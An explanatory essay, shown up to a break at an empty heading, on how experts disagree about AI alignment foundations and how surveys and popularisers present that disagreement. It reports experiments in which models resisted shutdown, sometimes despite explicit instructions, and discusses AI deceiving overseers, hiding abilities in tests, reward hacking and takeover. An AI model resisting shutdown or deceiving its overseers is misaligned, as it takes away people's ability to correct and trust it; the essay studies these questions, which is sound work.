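# Expert disagreement about the foundations of AI alignment, and how to present it to the public

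## What consensus, unanimity and disagreement mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. They also disagree about several of the field's foundational questions, such as whether capable AI systems will come to pursue goals of their own. A question is foundational if its answer determines which problems, methods and evidence in a field make sense. Most people learn about such disputes from popularisers, meaning journalists, authors, video makers and researchers who explain a specialist subject to non-specialists. Popularisers often have only half a sentence to say where the experts stand, and the stock phrases for doing so are less precise than they seem.

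The standard argument that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Neither a system for curing a disease nor a system for winning at chess can do its job once it is switched off, so on this argument each has a reason to keep itself running. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals at once. If one of them is respect for what people want, that goal would weigh against the reason to stay on.

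*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students versions of the question. Of these, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

A writer could defend several different sentences with these figures. "Experts say that advanced AI will want to preserve itself" is true if a couple of experts say so, even if a thousand others think the idea is nonsense. "Most experts say" requires a majority, which 51% of Field's respondents barely is, though many readers will picture something nearer 80%. "Experts disagree" is also true, but it would be equally true if 97 in 100 were on one side. The remaining 49% of Field's respondents include people who chose the neutral midpoint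 of a five-point scale, though readers could easily mistake them all for opponents.

### Degrees of agreement

The philosopher Dellsén distinguishes unanimity, consensus and dissensus in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*. Unanimity means that virtually no relevant expert disagrees with a claim, though Dellsén sets the threshold at a strict 100%. Consensus means that a large majority accepts the claim, while a real minority rejects it or is uncertain. A group that divides 51 to 49 has a majority but not a consensus. When disagreement is widespread and no position dominates, the question is an open split, which Dellsén calls a dissensus.

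Under these definitions, a consensus can exist despite some disagreement, but not despite widespread disagreement. Dellsén even argues that a little dissent can make a consensus more trustworthy. People are dissenters only relative to a consensus, so if enough people reject the leading view that no consensus remains, they are no longer dissenters.

Dellsén thinks that no single level of agreement is the correct threshold for consensus, and that the amount required depends on the context. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) treats a vote as a measuring instrument. It measures agreement as p = Y / (Y + N), where Y is the number of votes for a claim and N is the number against. There is a consensus for the claim if p reaches some threshold T, which must be above one half, and a consensus against it if p is 1 − T or lower. If p falls between these values, the vote is evidence that no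 consensus exists. If too few people vote, the result is null and doesn't show whether there is a consensus.

Someone using the formula still has to choose T and decide whom to count. Field also asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, that is, beings whose own welfare should matter to us. Of the respondents, 57% agreed, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral. With a two-thirds threshold, this result passes if the neutral answers are left out, as Flater's simplest version does with abstentions, because p is then 57/78, or 73%. It fails if they are counted, because support is then 57%. Field classes this result as "broad consensus" but puts the 51% on self-preservation, six percentage points lower, among the matters that divide opinion.

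It can also be unclear what accepting a claim means. Many experts assign a claim a probability rather than simply believing or disbelieving it. Dellsén uses the term "credence-consensus" for cases where nearly everyone's probability lies within a small margin of the same number. If almost all researchers put the chance that an AI system will resist shutdown close to 30%, they would have a credence-consensus, but few would answer yes if asked whether it will resist. Experts can also accept a claim in the sense of treating it as true for working purposes. An engineer may design every safeguard as though the system will resist shutdown while doubting that it will. A field could therefore be close to consensus on designing for shutdown resistance but badly split on whether to expect it.

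Differences in influence also complicate the meaning of consensus. Dellsén imagines a theory that only a minority endorses, but that minority includes everyone who decides what the field investigates and publishes. It is natural in some ways to say that such a field has reached a consensus, even though a head count would not show one.

Disagreements over foundational questions can be especially hard to resolve, and Thomas Kuhn's account of science suggests why. Kuhn held that scientists in a settled discipline share a paradigm, a set of central theories, definitions, methods and model solutions, which they use to settle smaller disagreements. When they dispute the paradigm itself, they have no agreed way to decide who is right. Dellsén reports an objection from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that if rival camps share no standards, it is hard to see how one ever wins over the other,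 yet in practice consensus often forms quickly after an upheaval. Dellsén suggests that this can happen because scientists trust one another's judgement, so a conclusion that a few have reached can spread fast. By the same reasoning, a conclusion will not spread this way when the few who have examined the evidence disagree.

### Counting opinions and answering objections

So far, consensus has meant agreement found by counting, but people also use the word for agreement that a group reaches by argument. *Expert Consensus in Science* (2025) makes a related distinction between consensus that forms spontaneously among scientists and consensus that comes from a formal deliberative process, which complex questions often need.

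The clearest statement of the deliberative idea comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet. It works by "rough consensus", which means the group proceeds once it has answered the objections, even if some members still object. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) says the chair of a working group should ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group then examines each objection. It may change the proposal or persuade the objector that the flaw is tolerable. If it does neither, it may still conclude, for reasons it can state, that a real flaw is not worth fixing. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still protests, but may not justify that decision by the number of people who called the objection invalid.

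Resnick concludes that rough consensus does not depend on how many people are on each side, which surprises newcomers. If a hundred participants support a protocol, and a few reply that it will congest the network and has no means of backing off, there is no consensus, rough or otherwise, until someone answers them. In his second example, half a dozen active experts have considered and answered one member's objection, and the member then recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to post messages of support. If the chair asks the recruits for anything new and they have nothing to add, rough consensus stands, with about five people for and a hundred against. Nor does it count as agreement when objectors give up from exhaustion or trade their objections for favours elsewhere, since the technical problem is still there.

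The IETF has not fully settled its own definition of rough consensus. According to an older procedural document, 51% of a working group is not rough consensus and 99% is better than rough. Resnick denies that percentages can determine consensus, but his memo is informational and, as Flater points out, does not overrule the older text.

Two other standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, combine argument with voting. Their joint directives, ISO/IEC (2026), define consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. The process must also try to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity", and Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary,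 has the same wording. Opponents who persist have a right to be heard but cannot veto a decision. At later stages the national bodies vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so opponents have to give reasons even when voting.

A weakness of deliberation is that someone must judge when an objection has been answered. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership alone makes that judgement. Flater cites a case study of a Swedish committee on information security standards in which most participants stayed silent and a small active group decided which resistance was strong enough to matter. A count does not require such a judgement, but it does not show whether everyone considered and rejected an objection or nobody heard it.

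AI alignment has no chair or membership roll, so nobody can declare that researchers have answered the case for or against shutdown resistance. A standards body also has to publish a standard, which gives it a reason to close questions that researchers can leave open for decades. A reported consensus among AI experts is therefore usually a count of their opinions, and the figure does not show how well the majority has answered the minority's arguments.

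### Evidence, meanings and values

Experts who disagree may have different evidence, or read the same evidence differently. The tests of shutdown resistance are a good example. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive one so far, thirteen leading models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received notice that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The experimenters scored a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three 2025 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a line to the user's message telling them to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experimenters' own paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), reports rates of up to 97%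 in some models despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

One can read this as an early sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more mundane explanation: Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. In the comments on that paper, one researcher replied that the results better fit another explanation, in which the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but does not find this compelling enough to override explicit orders. Thorstad objects that no model in the maths test was about to cause serious harm, so the results support only weak conclusions about shutdown in a catastrophe. More and better experiments, particularly on newer models, could narrow this disagreement.

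Experiments can't settle a disagreement in which the parties mean different things by the same word. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Nick Bostrom's influential statement of instrumental convergence: that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses another definition, on which a goal is convergent if most final goals make pursuing it rational. Someone who calls instrumental convergence obvious may therefore not disagree with someone who calls it unproven, if the former means the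 first of Thorstad's two claims and the latter means the second. The quickest way to check is to replace the term with each person's definition and see whether they still disagree.

Experts can also disagree because their values differ. Two researchers could agree on how likely a system is to resist shutdown and still differ over how much usefulness to sacrifice to prevent it. Thorstad's paper on shutdown discusses this sacrifice, known as a safety tax, using agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. The agents collect coins on a grid. In Thorstad's example, a button extends the game from two steps to five, and an ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about length picks the short game about half the time, and would do so no matter how many coins it could collect in a longer one. Whether that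 sacrifice is reasonable or excessive depends partly on how likely the danger is, which is a matter of evidence, and partly on how much one minds the worst outcome, which is a matter of values.

### What to ask of a survey

Much of what popularisers report about expert opinion on AI comes from surveys. Three questions matter most in judging a survey, and Field's can serve as an example.

1. Whom did the surveyors invite? Most of Field's invitations went to authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Others went to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The mix matters because the groups think differently. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, and the academics averaged 2.93. Invite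 more of either group and the headline moves.

2. Who answered? The share of invited people who reply is the response rate. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a rate of 10%. If all 111 rated the statement on self-preservation, the 51% who agreed come to about 57 people, or 5% of those invited. A low rate does not prove that the result is wrong. It does leave open whether the people who replied care more about the subject, or worry more, than those who deleted the email.

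3. What exactly did they ask? Field's statement on self-preservation covers drives for control as well, says that they will emerge "spontaneously", and gives no date. A respondent could reject it because of any one of these details and still expect trouble with off-switches. The statement about turning AIs off contains the word "always", which makes it easy for a cautious person to refuse. Order matters as well as wording: Resnick warns IETF chairs that asking first who supports a proposal can draw more support than asking the same thing after some negatively framed questions.

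## What alignment researchers dispute among themselves

Surveys record researchers' answers but not their reasoning. Alignment researchers have written down much of theirs, and people in the field still refer to an exchange from June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

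### Common ground

One commenter under Christiano's post uses it to correct people who have followed the debate on social media and think a united safety camp opposes the optimists. Christiano, who is not one of those optimists, thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. Once AI has a large impact on the world, he expects it to transform the world beyond recognition within years rather than decades, and perhaps within months. He thinks no current plan for aligning AI is likely to work without a lot of revision. He also thinks firms will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force anyone to solve it in time.

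Christiano also agrees that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk each year. If that is right, the lack of consensus today isn't a sign of safety. It isn't a sign of danger either, since there would also be no consensus if the danger were imaginary.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he denies that present techniques are on course to achieve even that at the first attempt that matters.

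Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mostly over how likely disaster is and how confident anyone can be about it. Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises good considerations but asserts conclusions much stronger than his arguments support. Christiano points out that society has put very little effort into alignment so far, so we mostly don't know how hard it is.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes the same split in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) He divides the people called "doomers" into two groups, though he says this is a caricature. The larger group puts the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%, and does not expect AI to be ruthless by default. The smaller group, which includes Byrnes, does expect that, and considers a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic.

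### What "alignment" means

Researchers disagree about what is supposed to be aligned, and with what. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts. Task Reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want, such as following instructions or describing a picture accurately. Social Judiciousness concerns AI in the settings where people use it, and a system is misaligned in this sense if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. Takeover Avoidance concerns whether highly capable future systems will steer the world towards outcomes that humans do not want.

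A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, succeeds at Task Reliability, but if it also gets people addicted, it fails at Social Judiciousness. Few people would dispute this. It is more controversial to claim that technical work can serve one concept while damaging another. For example, training a language model to make up fewer facts reduces misinformation. But Jha and colleagues argue that someone worried about takeover may object, because a more competent model that better understands its own situation could also be better at deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities during tests. Similarly, training a model to keep anything objectionable out of its written reasoning may spare users some offence while teaching the model to hide its intentions.

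These examples show that trade-offs are possible, but not how large they are. Jha and colleagues list as an open research question how often work to stop models making up facts measurably increases the abilities needed for scheming. They also concede that some work, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data, can serve several of the concepts with few drawbacks. Their conclusion that no single ideal could unify the three concepts seems too strong. Car buyers want both speed and low fuel consumption, which conflict, yet they can still judge one car better than another. The distinction between the concepts still matters in practice. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between them, so an auditor could check a model for demographic bias when the worry was whether it could copy itself, or the reverse.

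Yudkowsky and Christiano are both concerned with takeover, but they use the word "alignment" differently. Christiano has long used a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. A human assistant who buys apples believing the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges, is aligned but misinformed. Better knowledge therefore makes an AI more useful without making it more aligned. Under this definition, an AI that sincerely serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant, because what an AI ought to want is a separate problem.

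Yudkowsky counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He also says that success requires a "pivotal" task, one large enough to stop everybody else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI), though he says he does not recommend it. Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal task is misguided, because aligned systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as doing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. This accounts for some of their disagreement about how hard alignment is, since a system that can stop every rival in the world is much more dangerous to align than one that helps with research.

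The meaning of "alignment" is just as unsettled outside this exchange. Roko's forum post *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* describes Twitter polls that split about evenly between defining it as making AI do what its developers or users intend and defining it as giving AI good goals. The respondents were self-selected followers, not a sample of experts, but the result at least suggests that a writer can't assume readers share a definition.

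Experiments could show how much the distinctions between definitions matter, though no observation could show that one definition is correct. If models that make up fewer facts are no better at hiding their abilities in tests, people can keep using one word for both kinds of work with less risk of misunderstanding each other.

### Whether capable systems will have goals of their own

The argument from instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting trouble from AI that nobody designed to be hostile. Yudkowsky and Byrnes each give parts of the argument, which combine roughly as follows.

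1. People will build AI systems that can do very hard things that nobody has shown them how to do, such as running an innovative company for years or inventing a new science.
2. A system cannot do such things by acting at random. It must search for actions that lead to particular outcomes, which means it has something that works like a goal.
3. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, and training does not reliably produce the goal that the developers had in mind.
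4. For almost any goal, certain means are useful: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and gaining resources.
5. A capable enough system will recognise these means and use them, unless it also cares about something that outweighs them.
6. Present training methods will not reliably make it care about any such thing.

It follows that such a system will, by default, resist correction and take control from humans if it gets the chance.

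The easiest step to accept is that those means are useful. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". But by Thorstad's distinction from the previous section, a means can be useful to an agent that would never consider using it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the last two premises, and popular versions of the argument that go straight from "useful" to "will do it" leave them out.

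Yudkowsky's best evidence that training won't instil the intended goal is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. He calls this the only case we know of in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. Christiano agrees that training a system to maximise reward does not generally produce a system that wants reward, but he thinks evolution is a weak analogy because developers can shape a model on purpose. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the range of behaviour we see in humans today. With careful breeders, he thinks the method might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

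Corrigibility is a system's willingness to accept correction, including being shut down. Yudkowsky argues that it conflicts with the reasoning of any system that is good at working out how to reach its goals. He compares training such a system to be corrigible to teaching 222 + 222 = 555, as a special exception, to a system that has mastered arithmetic. The exception might hold on familiar problems but fail on new ones. MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to bring it about. Christiano replies that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields solve routinely, so its failure is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

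This picture of AI seems bizarre to many outsiders, because neither people nor chatbots usually behave like that. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, takes the reaction seriously even though he shares the pessimists' conclusion. He explains it by a hypothesised part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when people we admire approve of us, or when we merely imagine that they would. As a result, we take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

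Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also explains how people manage long-term plans. He argues that someone can put up with the unpleasantness of saving for a car they'll get in three months because they are rewarded straight away with pride in being the sort of person who saves. He thinks it also explains why we don't mind our goals changing as we grow older, so long as people we admire would approve. An agent without Approval Reward that wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that goal until it succeeded. If you secretly rewarded a robot whenever you noticed it following rules, Byrnes expects it would learn something closer to a desire to be noticed following rules.

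Approval Reward may be what outweighs the pull of self-preservation and power in the argument above. Byrnes thinks that whether AI will have it depends on how people build the AI. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Large language models (LLMs) do show human-like concern for approval because they learned from human text, but pessimists call this behaviour fake or brittle. Byrnes says "Beats me" about who is right, and he doesn't expect LLMs to lead to AGI anyway.

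In his early 2026 essay, Byrnes explains more fully why he sets LLMs aside. He sees only two realistic ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can search for actions that bring about what it wants, or imitate what skilled humans would do. He thinks LLMs get almost all their abilities from imitation, so they inherit ordinary human decency. But he also thinks imitation can never take a system far beyond the human data. He therefore expects developers eventually to switch to a different design or alter LLMs to search for outcomes too, and he thinks either change would bring the ruthlessness back. He asks readers to imagine millions of LLMs in a sealed box for thousands of years. For them to emerge with new sciences, something inside the box must decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection has to be goal-directed, and that over the centuries it would outweigh what the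 models had learned from people.

A commenter made two good objections. The first is that developers use more and more reinforcement learning on LLMs, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The second is that humans invented their sciences through goal-directed thinking without becoming ruthless, because they had social instincts, and an AI that starts from a close imitation of humans might do the same. Byrnes has an argument that progress in the box needs goals, but a much weaker one that those goals must displace everything else.

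The growing use of reinforcement learning should provide evidence. If models that gain most of their ability from reinforcement learning on long tasks, judged only by results, still don't cheat when they easily could, Byrnes's position becomes harder to defend. If cheating and deception rise steadily with the amount of this training, the claim that present methods do not reliably counteract them becomes much more plausible.

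### Whether good behaviour carries over to stronger systems

Developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless, because they can't let it kill people and then correct it. They hope that what it learns will hold where its mistakes could be deadly. Yudkowsky thinks a huge part of the danger comes from the difference between these two settings. A much more capable system has options that a weaker one never had, and it may think in ways that nobody has tested.

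Yudkowsky expects abilities to survive this jump better than good intentions do, which he summarises in the slogan that capabilities generalise further than alignment. If a system has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail, and training corrects the error. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. A model that wants to help people and one that wants people to rate it as helpful may act identically until the second finds a way to get high ratings without helping. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence seems to have a relatively simple core that training can stumble on, and that alignment has no equally simple core.

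Christiano concedes that an AI is more likely to learn an accurate model of its environment than a general habit of being nice. But he sees no reason for the huge jump, because developers can keep training their systems as these gradually become more intelligent. He also doubts that AI will have to perform some enormous task with no practice. He expects early systems to handle large projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining them, at first alongside many humans. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about how trained behaviour extends to new situations sloppy, and says we mostly don't know yet how it does.

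Much of this argument now concerns the characters, or personas, that developers give their chatbots. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that a few dozen examples may be enough to bring out a "helpful" and "harmless" persona, because the model has already learned such characters from human writing. But it questions whether personas fully explain how AI behaves even now, and calls it risky to rely on them for superintelligence. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful on a related point. It accepts that motives unlike ours make a system's behavior in unfamiliar cases harder to predict, but it cites two partial reassurances: how well alignment works on current systems and how often machine learning handles unfamiliar inputs successfully.

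Byrnes thinks that reassurance applies only to the current kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects failures that now seem manageable to "come roaring back" in the next paradigm, because programmers write the reward functions of reinforcement learning in code rather than in ordinary language. A programmer can easily ask an LLM to be considerate, but would find it very hard to write a formula for consideration. This worry is separate from Yudkowsky's, because good behaviour might not carry over to a system that isn't an LLM even if it carried over perfectly from each LLM to the next.

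If a safeguard that worked on one model fails on a stronger successor, that clearly supports Yudkowsky. A long run of safeguards that hold supports Christiano less clearly, since a system that wanted to keep its influence would also behave well during training. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, beyond some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would produce the same good behaviour. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell these motives apart. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about whether they can learn to do so, though he agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it.

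### Whether failures will come in time to correct them

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them break. Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working once a failure can kill everyone, so developers have to get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try. They can collect plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he fears that many of the important problems won't have shown up by then.

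Yudkowsky supports this with a rough calculation. Fooling developers by behaving well takes a fairly capable AI, so this problem won't appear in weak systems. If we know nothing else, we might guess that it falls in the middle of the order in which such problems naturally appear. About half of the problems would then first appear after the deception had begun. Some might not appear until the danger is real, because an AI can't seriously weigh an opportunity to overpower humanity until it has one. Yudkowsky also expects sharp jumps in ability, which could set off several problems at once.

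Christiano replies that the calculation doesn't change the odds much. He argues that developers who fail to solve deception are doomed regardless of the other problems, while those who solve it can go on to study the problems that remain. He also sees no reason they can't start studying deception early. But developers would have to know they had really solved deception, and a sufficiently good deceiver would also pass their tests.

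Christiano also disagrees more broadly with Yudkowsky about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky's scenarios often feature a system that conceals its abilities until it can win outright, for instance by designing self-replicating molecular machines. Christiano points out that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, he argues, earlier ones will have done things only slightly less impressive. He also doubts that an AI will suddenly become "smart enough to improve itself". He expects AI to speed up research, including alignment research, the way human researchers do, a little at first and then more. He admits that this doesn't eliminate the alignment problem.

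Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano thinks that abilities will grow without large gaps, but that the world could change beyond recognition within months. People can notice a problem in that time and still fail to fix it. In 2019 he gave about even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have tried to find results that would support one side. In late 2021 they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games. Yudkowsky suggested that its reported performance, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time. A couple of weeks earlier, he had called a different result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Neither result ended the argument, and they still disagreed in their exchange the following June.

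A longer record would be better evidence than any one program. It would support Christiano's view if weaker versions of each dangerous ability keep appearing first, and developers have time to study and contain them before the stronger versions arrive. It would support Yudkowsky's view if a model that is harmless on every test is followed by a successor that can overwhelm its developers' safeguards. It would also support his view if problems that developers thought they had fixed return in more capable models, which he explicitly predicts may happen.

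### Whether experiments on present models bear on the question

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that we must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that we can't learn anything useful from experiments before it. He accepts the first but rejects the second. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't answer, and standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they can't yet meet. An ordinary research field could make progress on all of these. But in his view, nothing forces developers to wait for the answers before they build AGI. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

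Yudkowsky does accept that experiments could help, if researchers try to produce future problems early in the laboratory, where they can observe them. This helps to the extent that they correctly foresee which problems will arise, manage to produce them all, and find solutions that still work on the real versions. He calls meeting all these conditions "possibly kinda hard". He expects training against a laboratory version of a takeover attempt to produce only local patches, which would break in a superintelligence.

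In the shutdown tests described in the previous section, telling the models to comply with shutdown nearly ended the resistance in some models but not in others. Nobody disputes that this is useful to know about those models. It is relevant to superintelligence only if the models resisted for something like the reason a superintelligence would, and if a similar instruction would still work on a system with far more to gain by ignoring it.

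Researchers who worry about takeover have no superhuman systems to test, so they study stand-in questions, such as whether a current model has something like preferences and whether those are acceptable. Jha and colleagues sensibly suggest calling this work "Preference Alignment" rather than "alignment". A critic could then accept that a model showed worrying preferences and still deny that the finding is evidence about takeover.

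All three researchers draw on existing systems, but they disagree about which ones resemble future AI. Byrnes says that judging a future reinforcement-learning agent by today's LLMs is like judging a human by a frogfish because both are animals. But he does cite decades of experience with earlier reinforcement-learning programs, which were notorious for exploiting loopholes in their instructions. Yudkowsky relies on human evolution. Christiano prefers animal breeding, and in 2022 he also pointed to five years of progress in language models. He took that progress as significant evidence that training AI to imitate human thought might still be competitive when AI transforms the economy, and put the chance of this at about 50%.

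One way to test these analogies is to use them to make predictions. Christiano argues that if the past twenty years support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict coming developments better than people who don't share them. He offers to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chooses. He is unimpressed by the record so far, and notes that Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. In his view, Yudkowsky's track record is impossible to assess because so many of the predictions apply only to some later stage of AI. A theory about superintelligence could be true and still yield few predictions about weaker systems. But people would then have to judge it on its arguments alone, and Christiano complained in 2022 that most of those arguments had not yet appeared in public in a form that others could examine carefully.

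## Large surveys of AI researchers and their conflicting headlines

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is a typical AI researcher, but two large surveys of the wider field seem to contradict each other. In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, later drew the opposite conclusion from a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 researchers: "Our survey suggests not". Both results were real, but the teams had asked different questions.

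### What the two teams asked

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers who publish on AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the third survey, from October 2023. All 2,778 respondents had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Each got one of three similar questions about extinction. About half got the most general version, which was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them said 5% or more.

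The headlines dropped the second half of that phrase. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and Grace thinks the share for extinction may be low.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL survey, which sampled people who had written AI preprints. The team kept 4,260 responses, given in the summer of 2024 by people working in at least 92 countries. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted these answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three categories to each. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, and existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

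When a survey asks respondents for one worry, each worry gets a small percentage. Only 3.8% of the UCL answers mentioned inequality and 1.3% the environment, but few people would report that AI researchers are unconcerned about either. Grace and colleagues instead asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. Of their respondents, 71% thought worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86% thought the same of false information, which 8.8% of the UCL answers mentioned.

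The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" is a separate category with 4.0%, as are "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One respondent in the disempowerment category predicts that humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts' question would cover. The five categories add up to 12% at most, and less if some answers fall into several. Many of these answers aren't about catastrophe, so the figure for AI Impacts' broader notion of existential risk is between 3.4% and 12%, still a small minority.

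### Both results from the same people

Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions. The numbers below are invented, but they roughly match what the two teams found.

| Chance of extinction or similar | Researchers | Name it as their main worry | Name something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 5% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 3 | 97 |

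If the researchers line up from the lowest probability to the highest, the two in the middle both say 5%, so the median is 5%. In total, 55 of them say 5% or more. When the same 100 people are asked for their main worry, three name extinction. One newspaper can report that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and another can report that only 3% are most worried about it. Both reports can be true because 52 people think the chance is at least 5% but worry more about something else.

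Readers can't work out either result from the other. If 97 of the researchers thought extinction was impossible and three thought it had a 50% chance, the UCL result could still be 3%. AI Impacts' median would still be 5% even if all 55 who said 5% or more also named extinction as their main worry.

Some readers will find the 29 people in the third row hard to believe, because someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of human extinction might be expected to put it ahead of fake videos. But these people may think extinction is far off, or worry more about harms they already see. They may also have given 10% only because a survey asked for a number, and the number may have little to do with how they usually think. We can't tell from the two surveys which explanation is right, because neither team asked the same people both questions.

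The top worries are broadly the same in both surveys. Of the 11 scenarios in the AI Impacts survey, a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly ranked seventh for extreme concern, well behind false information. Respondents to both surveys were also optimistic on balance. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

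Risk rankings can change with the question, even within one study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the next five years. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth on that question but twentieth for severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because experts could choose their top three from all 24 risks but rated severity only for risks in their own areas.

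### How wording changes the answers

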